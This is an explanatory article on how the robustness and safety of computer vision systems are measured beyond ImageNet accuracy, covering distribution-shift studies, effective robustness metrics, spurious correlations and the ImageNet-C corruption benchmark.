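# Measuring the robustness and safety of computer vision systems alongside their technical progress

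## What robustness and safety mean for a vision system, and what an accuracy score leaves out

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows, where they are in the frame, or whether a scan contains a tumour. Researchers have mostly tracked its progress by the share of a fixed set of test photographs that a program labels correctly. That share has risen greatly since 2010, but the increase does not mean that vision systems now fail less often in fog, when someone tampers with the image, or in places where a mistake can injure a person, so their performance in these conditions needs to be measured separately.

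### Classifiers, ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for every label on a fixed list, and answers with the label that scores highest. To train one, developers collect a training set of images that people have already labelled, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They then test the model on images not used in training, called the test set. The model's accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly.

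The best-known test comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images organised by the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that made it a standard. The organisers chose 1,000 categories, gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, gave each photograph one correct label, and kept the test labels secret. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), a paper from one of the competing teams, reports that the 2012 edition had 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the model's highest-scoring label matches the assigned label. The contest used the more lenient top-5 rule, which accepts an answer if the assigned label is among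 the model's five best guesses.

By that rule, the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A trained human gets about 5% wrong on the same task. The organisers then retired the classification track, but researchers kept using the data, and top-1 accuracy on the validation images is still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). The team relabelled all 50,000 of those images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from several classes. The strongest model in their comparison, EVA-02, scores 91.3% against the original labels. At that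 level, a model may gain another point as much by agreeing with wrong labels as by recognising objects better.

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence value. Its recall is the share of real objects it finds, its miss rate is the share it misses, and its precision is the share of its boxes that match a real object. A box usually counts as a match if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) traces this convention to an earlier contest called PASCAL VOC. Average precision combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds into one number.

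A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in free text, so its accuracy score depends on how evaluators match its words to the list of classes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, on 31,250 ImageNet images. It scored 43.4% when they gave it the full list of classes and required an exact match, and 62.0% on the same images and labels when they let it answer freely and matched its words to the nearest class name.

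### Capability, robustness and safety

The capability of a camera-based pedestrian detector for cars is how well it does its task under ordinary test conditions, meaning the share of pedestrians it finds in photographs much like the ones it learned from. Its robustness is how well that performance holds up when the inputs differ, because of rain on the lens, a city where street furniture and clothing are different, or a sticker designed to fool it. Its safety is how rarely it causes or contributes to harm in use, which here means how rarely the car hits anyone.

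These meanings are close to the official ones. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, takes its definitions from an international standard. The guidance, now under revision, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. NIST also warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension.

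Safety, unlike capability and robustness, is a property of the whole system. One can measure the capability and robustness of a detector alone, but whether the car hits people also depends on its speed, its brakes, its other sensors, the software that tracks a pedestrian from frame to frame, and what the human at the wheel does. A mediocre detector may be safe enough in a delivery cart that moves at walking pace, while an excellent one may not be safe enough in a car whose makers trust it and so allow the car to go faster. The essay *System safety engineering* (2014) takes its central sentence from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that "Safety is a system property, not a component property". *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial plant, concludes that one cannot determine safety by adding up the reliability of the parts.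 A detector's test scores are therefore at best indirect evidence about safety, and the direct evidence is what happens on the road, especially crashes.

### How accuracy can rise while other trends stay hidden

Accuracy can improve for years without revealing whether robustness or safety has improved, for three reasons.

The test images behind an accuracy score resemble the training images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) recounts that ImageNet's curators formed the evaluation sets by a process that closely followed the original collection. This is deliberate, and it is sound practice for comparing algorithms. But if a pedestrian detector's developers collect both their training and test images on dry days in the same few cities, the score can rise every year without showing how the detector performs in snow.

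Averages also hide failures that are rare or that fall on one group. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the average difference in miss rate was 20.14%. Size probably explains part of this, because the pedestrians they missed tended to have smaller bounding boxes, as children do. Suppose that one pedestrian in twenty is a child and that a detector misses 4% of adults and 24% of children, which gives an overall miss rate of 5%. If its developers halve the miss rate for adults, the overall rate drops to 3.1%, even though the detector still misses 24% of children. Averages hide single rare failures in the same way. In the tests behind *EPSM* (2025), a safety metric for driving perception, the detector found most objects and its mean safety score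 was about 0.7, but individual scenes scored as low as 0.02 because it had missed something critical.

An accuracy score also leaves out how much harm an error could cause. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from the complaint that standard detection metrics treat every object within range alike, whatever its type or speed. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) works through one street scene with nine objects. The detector finds five and invents none, so its precision is 100% and its recall 55.6%. One of the four it misses is a cyclist, but precision and recall would be the same if that object were a parked van. The proposed metric gives the whole scene a score of 0 because a collision with a cyclist is likely to be fatal, though this rule is harsh and open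 to argument.

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, tested whether detectors rank differently when the score covers only nearby pedestrians. They trained 44 detectors, eleven runs of each of four designs, and first computed the usual score, a miss rate averaged over nine confidence thresholds. They then scored the detectors only on clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the distance in which a car at 30 km/h can brake, and counted only false alarms unrelated to any real pedestrian. The four designs scored 9.1%, 10.5%, 11.0% and 11.6% on the usual measure. On the second, the best design stayed first at 1.6%, but the other three reversed order. The design that had been last came second at 1.9%, and the one that had been second came last at 2.8%. The usual score mostly reflects distant pedestrians,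 who outnumber the near ones in the data by 1,269 to 348. It still identified the best design, but it was a poor guide to how well the other three detect pedestrians in time to brake, although some of the differences are within the noise because the data has so few near pedestrians.

### Two systems with 95% accuracy

Two systems with the same accuracy score can behave very differently, as a made-up example shows. It reduces the pedestrian task to a yes-or-no question, whether someone is in the car's path. Both systems answer that question for 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show a pedestrian and 9,000 show an empty road.

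| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed (of 1,000) | 10 | 400 |
| False alarms (of 9,000 empty roads) | 490 | 100 |
| Total errors | 500 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

System A misses one pedestrian in a hundred, and System B misses four in ten. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, A's errors add up to 1,490 units and B's to 40,100. The totals are equal only if a miss and a needless stop are equally bad, which is what accuracy assumes. But System A also brakes needlessly on about one empty road in eighteen, so drivers would switch it off or get hit from behind.

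Accuracy also depends on the mix of test images. On a real road, a pedestrian might be in the way in one image out of a thousand. With the same miss and false-alarm rates, A's accuracy would then be 94.6% and B's 98.9%, so the more dangerous system would score clearly higher. A system that always answered "no" would score higher than both, at 99.9%.

### What must hold before a better ImageNet score counts as progress

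Benchmark scores still have some value despite these problems, but the conclusions drawn from them need justification. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies methods from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to justify the step from a test score to a claim about ability. A measurement M supports a conclusion I only together with assumptions A (M ∧ A → I). The paper divides the inference from a better ImageNet score to general progress in image classification into three steps, each with its own assumptions.

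The step called generalization leads from the test images to new images of the same kind. We observe the average error on the test set, R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer for image i, yᵢ is the correct label, n is the number of images, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. (Accuracy is 1 − R̂.) We want to know the expected error over the whole population the images came from. The test error is a good estimate of it if the test images are independent of the model, are independent random draws from a single population, and are numerous enough. A test set of 50,000 images is large enough, since at an accuracy near 90% chance alone moves the result by only about a quarter of a percentage point either way. Independence from the model is less certain, because researchers have been choosing their designs by their results on these same images for more than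 a decade.

Extrapolating from ImageNet to other datasets requires that results stay similar when the images, the classes or the details of the problem change, and that a score under one metric be informative about scores under others. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that the ranking of models on ImageNet carries over well to other datasets, but their scores drop sharply even when the change is small.

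The last step, conceptualization, goes from datasets to the task as people understand it. The 1,000 classes must capture what matters in classifying images, the photographs must represent those classes, and the metric must reflect success. The top-5 rule is a poor measure of success. If the label is "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan counts as right. A model that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign counts as wrong, although all five are plausible for a picture of a dog sitting in a street.

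They conclude that ImageNet results can show that a newer model classifies images better than an older one, but that the newer model's 9% error rate shouldn't be taken as the rate to expect elsewhere.

A deployed model must meet further conditions that top-1 accuracy doesn't measure. The rule for using it must reflect how good or bad each outcome is, it must be fair across groups of people, and it must not have harmful side effects on the wider system. For the pedestrian detector, this means weighing the harm of missing a pedestrian, detecting children as reliably as adults, and checking how drivers behave once they trust the car.

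### The case for accuracy as a sufficient guide

There is a serious argument against scoring robustness separately from accuracy. Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, but argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that models that do better on ImageNet also do better elsewhere, and that this regularity helped the field advance for a decade. If this also holds for damaged, unusual and unfamiliar images, separate robustness scores mostly repeat the accuracy score and take extra work, and the sensible way to get a robust system is to build an accurate one.

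Several findings suggest that vision models that do well on a standard test also tend to do well on other images. *ConceptScope* (2025) reports that among 34 ImageNet models, those with higher accuracy on the most common kind of image for a class also tended to do better on the rarest kind. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on gradually altered images, larger models at first seemed more robust. That advantage disappeared after controlling statistically for standard accuracy, because the larger models were more accurate to begin with. *ImageNot* (2024) describes a dataset as large as ImageNet but designed to be as different from it as possible in other respects. The main model designs of the ImageNet years rank in the same order on both datasets.

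The *ImageNot* result is narrow because the researchers trained the models on the new images before testing them there. It shows that a good model design stays good when it gets new training data, which is a fact about capability. A pedestrian detector gets no such retraining before it first operates in snow. The other two findings concern models tested on images unlike their usual ones, and they make the argument testable. If accuracy is a sufficient guide, a model's standard accuracy should predict its score on changed images, and no training method or dataset should push a model far above or below that prediction.

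Even if the rankings matched perfectly, they would not be enough to judge safety. A regulator deciding whether a car may drive at night needs to know how many pedestrians it will fail to detect, and even the top-ranked detector may miss too many.

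## Separating robustness from accuracy when the photographs change

To test whether standard accuracy predicts how well a model does on other photographs, researchers need a second set of photographs with the same labels, many models to run on both sets, and a rule for what score to expect from each model on the second set.

### A second ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures from about the same years, hired workers on the same crowdsourcing site, gave them the original instructions, and drew 10,000 images from those the workers approved. When they ran a decade's worth of models on ImageNetV2, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

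| Model | Original accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Drop (points) | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method without neural networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

Under the contest's top-5 rule, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress at the pace of the early contests.

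To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Write L for an error rate, S and S′ for the old and new test images, and D and D′ for the populations the two sets came from. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The last bracket is random sampling error, which with 10,000 images is about one point in either direction. The first is the effect of tuning models for years on the same test images. This should have hurt the later models most, because they came after the most tuning, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. Each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. That leaves the middle bracket, a systematic difference between the two collections of photographs. Keeping only the easiest candidate images recovered the original accuracies almost exactly, so small decisions about which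 photographs to include can move a score by ten points.

### Five people take the same test

The new photographs might be harder for anyone to label. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five human labellers, all co-authors, who first trained on the 1,000 classes. Each then labelled 2,000 images over 28 days, half from the original set and half from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. Because about a fifth of the images have more than one valid label, the team counted any valid label as correct.

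None of the five labellers' scores differed by more than a point between the two sets. The best labeller got 97.3% on the old images and 96.5% on the new ones, and one did slightly better on the new ones. All the models' scores dropped by 5 to 8 points. A ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, went from 84.2% to 75.7%, and the strongest model, which was also trained on a billion Instagram photographs, went from 95.5% to 89.6%.

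The models' accuracy drops less here than under top-1 scoring, which suggests that some of the original drop came from accepting only one label per image. The rest is a weakness that the human labellers didn't share. There were only five labellers, and with 1,000 images per set, each score is uncertain by one or two percentage points. Three of them had reviewed the labels of these images earlier, though they then stayed away from the data for six months. The two who had never seen the images had equally steady accuracy across the sets.

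### Effective and relative robustness

Neither the score on the new photographs nor the drop from the old ones is a good measure of robustness by itself. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the new images, but mostly because it was more accurate to begin with. The size of the drop is misleading too, since it tends to shrink as accuracy rises, even in models with no special robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what ordinary models of the same standard accuracy achieve:

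ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the baseline, the shifted accuracy expected from acc₁. The model's effective robustness, ρ, is acc₂ minus this baseline.

To get β, they use only standard models, meaning those trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set without any robustness technique. They convert each accuracy p to logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), fit a straight line through the converted pairs, and convert the line's predictions back to percentages. The logit scale stretches the top end because accuracy stops at 100%, and a one-point gain near that limit removes a larger share of the errors. Going from 98% to 99% halves them, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. The logit scale also gave the best fit to the data.

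Suppose the fitted line has slope 1 and intercept −0.6. A model with 80% standard accuracy has a logit of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.786, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 68.7% on the shifted images. If the model actually scores 72%, its effective robustness is +3.3 points. For a model with 90% standard accuracy, the same line predicts 83.2%. The expected drop narrows from 11.3 points to 6.8 as standard accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, even though effective robustness has not changed.

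A positive ρ doesn't yet mean that a technique was worth using. Say the model with 80% and 72% is a modified version of one that scored 85% and 75.7%, exactly on the line. The modification added 3.3 points of effective robustness and still left the model worse on the shifted images than it was before. Relative robustness captures this:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f is the model without the technique and f′ is the model with it. In the example τ is −3.7 points. A useful technique needs to have both numbers above zero.

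### What 204 models showed in 2020

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, about a hundred times more data than earlier studies had. The models are old now, but the pattern they showed shaped later work.

Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs very well. Across the standard models, r², which is 1 when the line predicts every score perfectly, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2. It was 0.95 on both ObjectNet, a set of household and other objects in varied scenes, and single frames from the video collection ImageNet-Vid-Robust. It was 0.83 on frames from YTBB-Robust, a second video collection whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

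Most robustness techniques did little to raise a model's accuracy on new photographs beyond what its accuracy on the original test set predicted. The testbed had 86 models that used such techniques, for example training on distorted copies of the images or changing the network's design. Many of these models coped much better with artificial damage, but the improvement barely carried over to new photographs. Effective robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For deliberately altered images, the correlation was −0.05.

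The main exception was training on far more data, and even there the gains were small and uneven. On these single-image tests, a model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and one trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A third, trained on 300 million images from an internal Google dataset, had 1.1; its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same Google dataset had −0.23. The team also trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, and others on fewer classes, to see whether quantity alone matters. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed the same.

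Results were better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One model trained on extra data reached an effective robustness of 29.1 points, possibly because its training images included a lot of artwork. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-generating network, reached 11.2 points in combination with another augmentation method, but gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Calling a technique robust therefore makes little sense without naming the distribution shift.

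Effective and relative robustness disagreed most clearly on video. For each chosen frame, the test also includes up to 20 neighbouring frames that look the same to a person, and a model gets credit only if it labels all of them correctly. Models trained on images deliberately altered to fool them (adversarial training) did well on effective robustness, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But the versions built on ResNet-50 averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points on relative robustness. Adversarial training had reduced their accuracy on single frames so much that their smaller loss on neighbouring frames didn't make up for it. A ResNet-50 without adversarial training was the better choice, especially on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

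### The bend in the ImageNet-A curve

One of the shifted sets, ImageNet-A, behaved quite differently. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, taken from labelled images on Flickr and other sites, and it covers 200 of the ImageNet classes.

Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet and found two straight segments that meet at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored near chance (0.5% for 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

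Most of this comes from selecting images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Weaker models tend to fail on the same images, so they get almost none of them right. For stronger models, the selection magnifies gains. ResNet-50 gets about 24 in 100 ordinary ImageNet images wrong. A newer model that gets one of those 24 right gains one point on an ordinary test, but about four on a test made up only of the failures. The observed slope is even steeper, probably because a newer model also gets some images wrong that ResNet-50 got right, and those mistakes lower only its ordinary score.

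A single straight line can't serve as the baseline for such a curve, so the team fitted one on each side of the corner. Against that baseline, robustness techniques had little effect on ImageNet-A scores. Rapid gains on a test like this partly reflect better ordinary accuracy, and they also show that photographs chosen because one model misclassified them may not be hard for the next model. Taori and colleagues note the same pattern in a language test called Swag, where the best system scored 59% when the test was published and a new one reached 86% two months later.

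### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked in *Accuracy on the Line* how far the straight-line pattern extends beyond ImageNet. Existing theory gave little reason to expect the pattern. It only limits how much a model's accuracy can differ between two populations, based on some measure of the distance between them, and for most real shifts that limit allows almost any result.

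One study trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on standard test images against their accuracy on changed ones, using a scale very similar to the logit. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a straight line fit the results with R² = 0.996. For satellite images, the study compared accuracy on images from 2002 to 2013 with accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst-performing region, and R² was 0.984. For wildlife photographs from cameras at new locations, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line (R² = 0.881) from models trained from scratch (R² = 0.536).

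On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, even old methods fell on the same line as modern networks. One of these was nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. Training for longer, using more images of the same kind or changing the size of the network moved a model along the line but not off it. For shifts like these, the evidence supports treating accuracy as a sufficient guide, because the practical way to do better on the new images was to do better on the old ones.

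Miller and colleagues also found cases where models didn't follow the line. The most worrying is Camelyon17, in which models detect tumour tissue in slides of breast-cancer samples and are then tested on slides from a new hospital, with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from standard accuracy which of those models would work on its own slides. Models also followed the line much less closely under some artificial corruptions, Gaussian noise in particular, and on a different division of the wildlife photographs.

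### Why the line breaks

A spurious correlation, a pattern that helps in the training images but has no real connection to the answer, can break the linear relationship between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on new photographs. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on images that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, which learns to label any animal on grass as a cow. If the new photographs also show cows on grass, this rule raises both scores and the relationship holds, but if they show cows on beaches, it raises the original score and lowers the new one.

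Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data can reverse the usual relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on the original kind of photograph have lower accuracy on changed ones. A large enough network can reach 100% accuracy on its training images even when some labels are wrong, but only by memorising the mislabelled images. It does this using nuisance features, which are details of the image unrelated to the task. Memorising does limited harm to accuracy while those details keep their usual distribution, but much more when the distribution shifts.

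In a simplified setting with a linear classifier, they proved a lower bound on the damage. For an example that the classifier labels as positive, the chance that a shift flips the answer is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

n is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it puts on them (this τ is unrelated to relative robustness). γ is how strongly the shift pushes against those weights, σ is how much the shift varies, and C is the largest margin by which the classifier calls any example positive. The result requires C ≤ nτγ. As n grows, so does Γ, and an error becomes nearly certain.

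Their experiments support this. On satellite images, they made the labels correlate with geographic region, gave each label a 50% chance of being corrupted, and trained more than 400 networks. Among the networks that fitted the noisy training data perfectly, those with higher standard accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test. With clean labels the relationship was positive, and it stayed positive, though weaker, when training on noisy labels stopped before the networks had memorised all the training data. The relationship also turned negative on coloured handwritten digits once there was enough label noise. In the linear simulations, larger noisy datasets raised standard accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy.

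These cases are constructed, and corrupting half the labels is extreme. The reversal also needed both memorised noise and a spurious correlation that changed between the two tests. ImageNetV2 copies ImageNet's collection process, so it probably keeps most of ImageNet's accidental patterns. This may be why models' accuracies on the two datasets fall almost perfectly on a line.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) works out when a test on shifted data can reveal that a model relies on spurious patterns. It shows that under those conditions, models' accuracy on the shifted data should not have a strong positive correlation with their accuracy on the original data. Most of the popular benchmarks do show such a correlation. By this argument, that suggests the shift left the spurious patterns intact, so the results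 say little about how models would perform if those patterns broke.

In a second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for failures that average accuracy hides. They trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each model got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to find the subset of a given size from these images on which standard and shifted accuracy were most negatively correlated, and checked the result on models not used in the selection.

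Across models, accuracy on chest X-rays from familiar hospitals had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all 71,433 X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system. On a subset of 55,000 of those X-rays, the correlation was −0.60. So on about three quarters of the images, the models that were better on familiar hospitals tended to be worse, and accuracy on the remaining quarter varied enough between models to hide this. The models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs and with an enlarged central chest region. For wildlife photographs from a new camera, the overall correlation was 0.89, but on a subset of 1,000 images it was −0.77. The photographs in that subset tended to show half-hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the others looked more like the training images, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight.

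A search for subsets that break the correlation will tend to find some, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the procedure wasn't just collecting hard or mislabelled pictures. On one dataset of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset it found that broke the correlation was only 6% of the images. The X-ray result is hard to dismiss, and it is a strong reason not to rely on a straight line fitted to averages where errors could hurt patients.

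### When the models have different training data

Effective robustness has a further problem, which became serious with CLIP, a kind of model trained on pictures and their captions from the web. CLIP can classify an image by finding which of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog", fits best, so it doesn't need to be trained on ImageNet's labels. Early CLIP models appeared to have far more effective robustness than any models before them.

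Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that how robust a model looks depends on which test is used as the reference. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. At equal ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models did better on ImageNetV2 and so looked more robust. At equal accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models looked more robust. In both cases, the models that looked more robust were those whose training data didn't match the reference test. They did poorly on that test, which lowered the ImageNetV2 accuracy they had to exceed to look robust.

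Their remedy is to use a reference test for each kind of training data and predict shifted accuracy from both:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b),

where x and y are the two standard accuracies, expit is the inverse of the logit, and the weights w₁, w₂ and the constant b come from a regression over models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still the actual shifted accuracy minus the predicted one.

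The plane fits much better, and most of CLIP's advantage disappears. For models trained on ImageNet, on the web collection LAION, or on both, ImageNet accuracy alone explained little of the variation on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.216), while the two accuracies together explained nearly all of it (0.982). Average effective robustness across four shifted sets fell from 5.96 points to 0.00 for the LAION models and from 2.59 to 0.77 for the YFCC models. For publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION, which Shi and colleagues hadn't used to fit the plane, it fell from 22.6 to 1.3, but on ImageNet-R these models kept 7.5 points of their original 39.8-point advantage.

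CLIP's better results on sketches and paintings are still real, and someone who needs to classify sketches should still pick the model that classifies more of them correctly. But after the correction, there is no longer reason to think that CLIP's training method makes a model lose less accuracy on shifted images than its accuracy on familiar images would predict. Most of the difference comes from what each model had already seen, so it matters a lot whether the shifted images are really new to it.

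The remedy has limits. The reference tests for the web collections use labels that a program derived from captions. The remedy also assumes that the two reference sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted set, and it requires knowing what each model was trained on. When a commercial model's training data is private, nobody outside the company can tell whether it includes photographs that have been public for years, like those in ImageNetV2.

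### Newer models

Recent studies of large vision models have mostly measured other kinds of change, but they give little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. It applied nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. The models were generally not robust to these edits, which changed the numbers and lowered the accuracy of classifiers that relied on them. Because the study used edited copies of existing photographs, it doesn't settle how the models would do on new ones.

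*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models for reliance on spurious correlations. Most earlier benchmarks covered one narrow task with a spurious feature known in advance, such as birds on water or land backgrounds. SpuriVerse covers a wider range of situations, and the best model scored 37.9%. The tested models were trained on far more varied data than the ImageNet models of 2020, but they still made the same kind of mistake, such as relying on grass to recognize a cow. They are more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

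## Measuring the effect of blur, noise and other image damage

A second set of photographs usually differs from the first in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which difference caused it. Researchers can isolate one cause by damaging the original test images in a known way. The correct label normally stays the same, and any change in a model's answer must come from the damage.

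### How ImageNet-C damages images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of this kind. It uses programs to apply 15 corruptions, in four groups, to the ImageNet validation images. The noise group imitates the effects of dim light, the discrete nature of light and bit errors. The blur group imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards the object. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the digital group consists of changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

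Each of the 15 programs has five severity settings, from barely noticeable to almost unrecognisable, which gives 75 damaged versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" asks researchers not to train models on the corruptions used in its test. Earlier work had found that a network trained on one type of blur doesn't necessarily cope with other types, so a model trained on the test's corruptions would look more robust than it is. The benchmark provides four extra corruptions for tuning, which don't count towards the score. The score is an average over types of damage that aren't tailored to the model, so it gives little indication of how well the model would handle alterations that an attacker designs to fool it.

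### Two ways to score the damage

Corruptions differ in difficulty. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, gets 56.5% of images wrong when the brightness changes and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. For model f and corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where E(f, s, c) is the model's top-1 error at severity s and the sums run over the five severities. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. As a percentage, AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

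A model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on undamaged images. The relative version subtracts the clean error, so that only the loss from damage counts:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

(Despite its name, this measure is different from the relative robustness τ in the previous section.) Hendrycks and Dietterich's scores for the main networks of the time show how much the two measures can differ.

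| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, but the relative mCE rose slightly. For example, JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by 17.2 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%, and ResNet-50's by 22.8 points, from 23.9% to about 46.7%. ResNet-50 still makes fewer mistakes on compressed images (46.7 / 60.7 = 0.77), but compression raises its error by about 1.3 times as many points as AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement on damaged images, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

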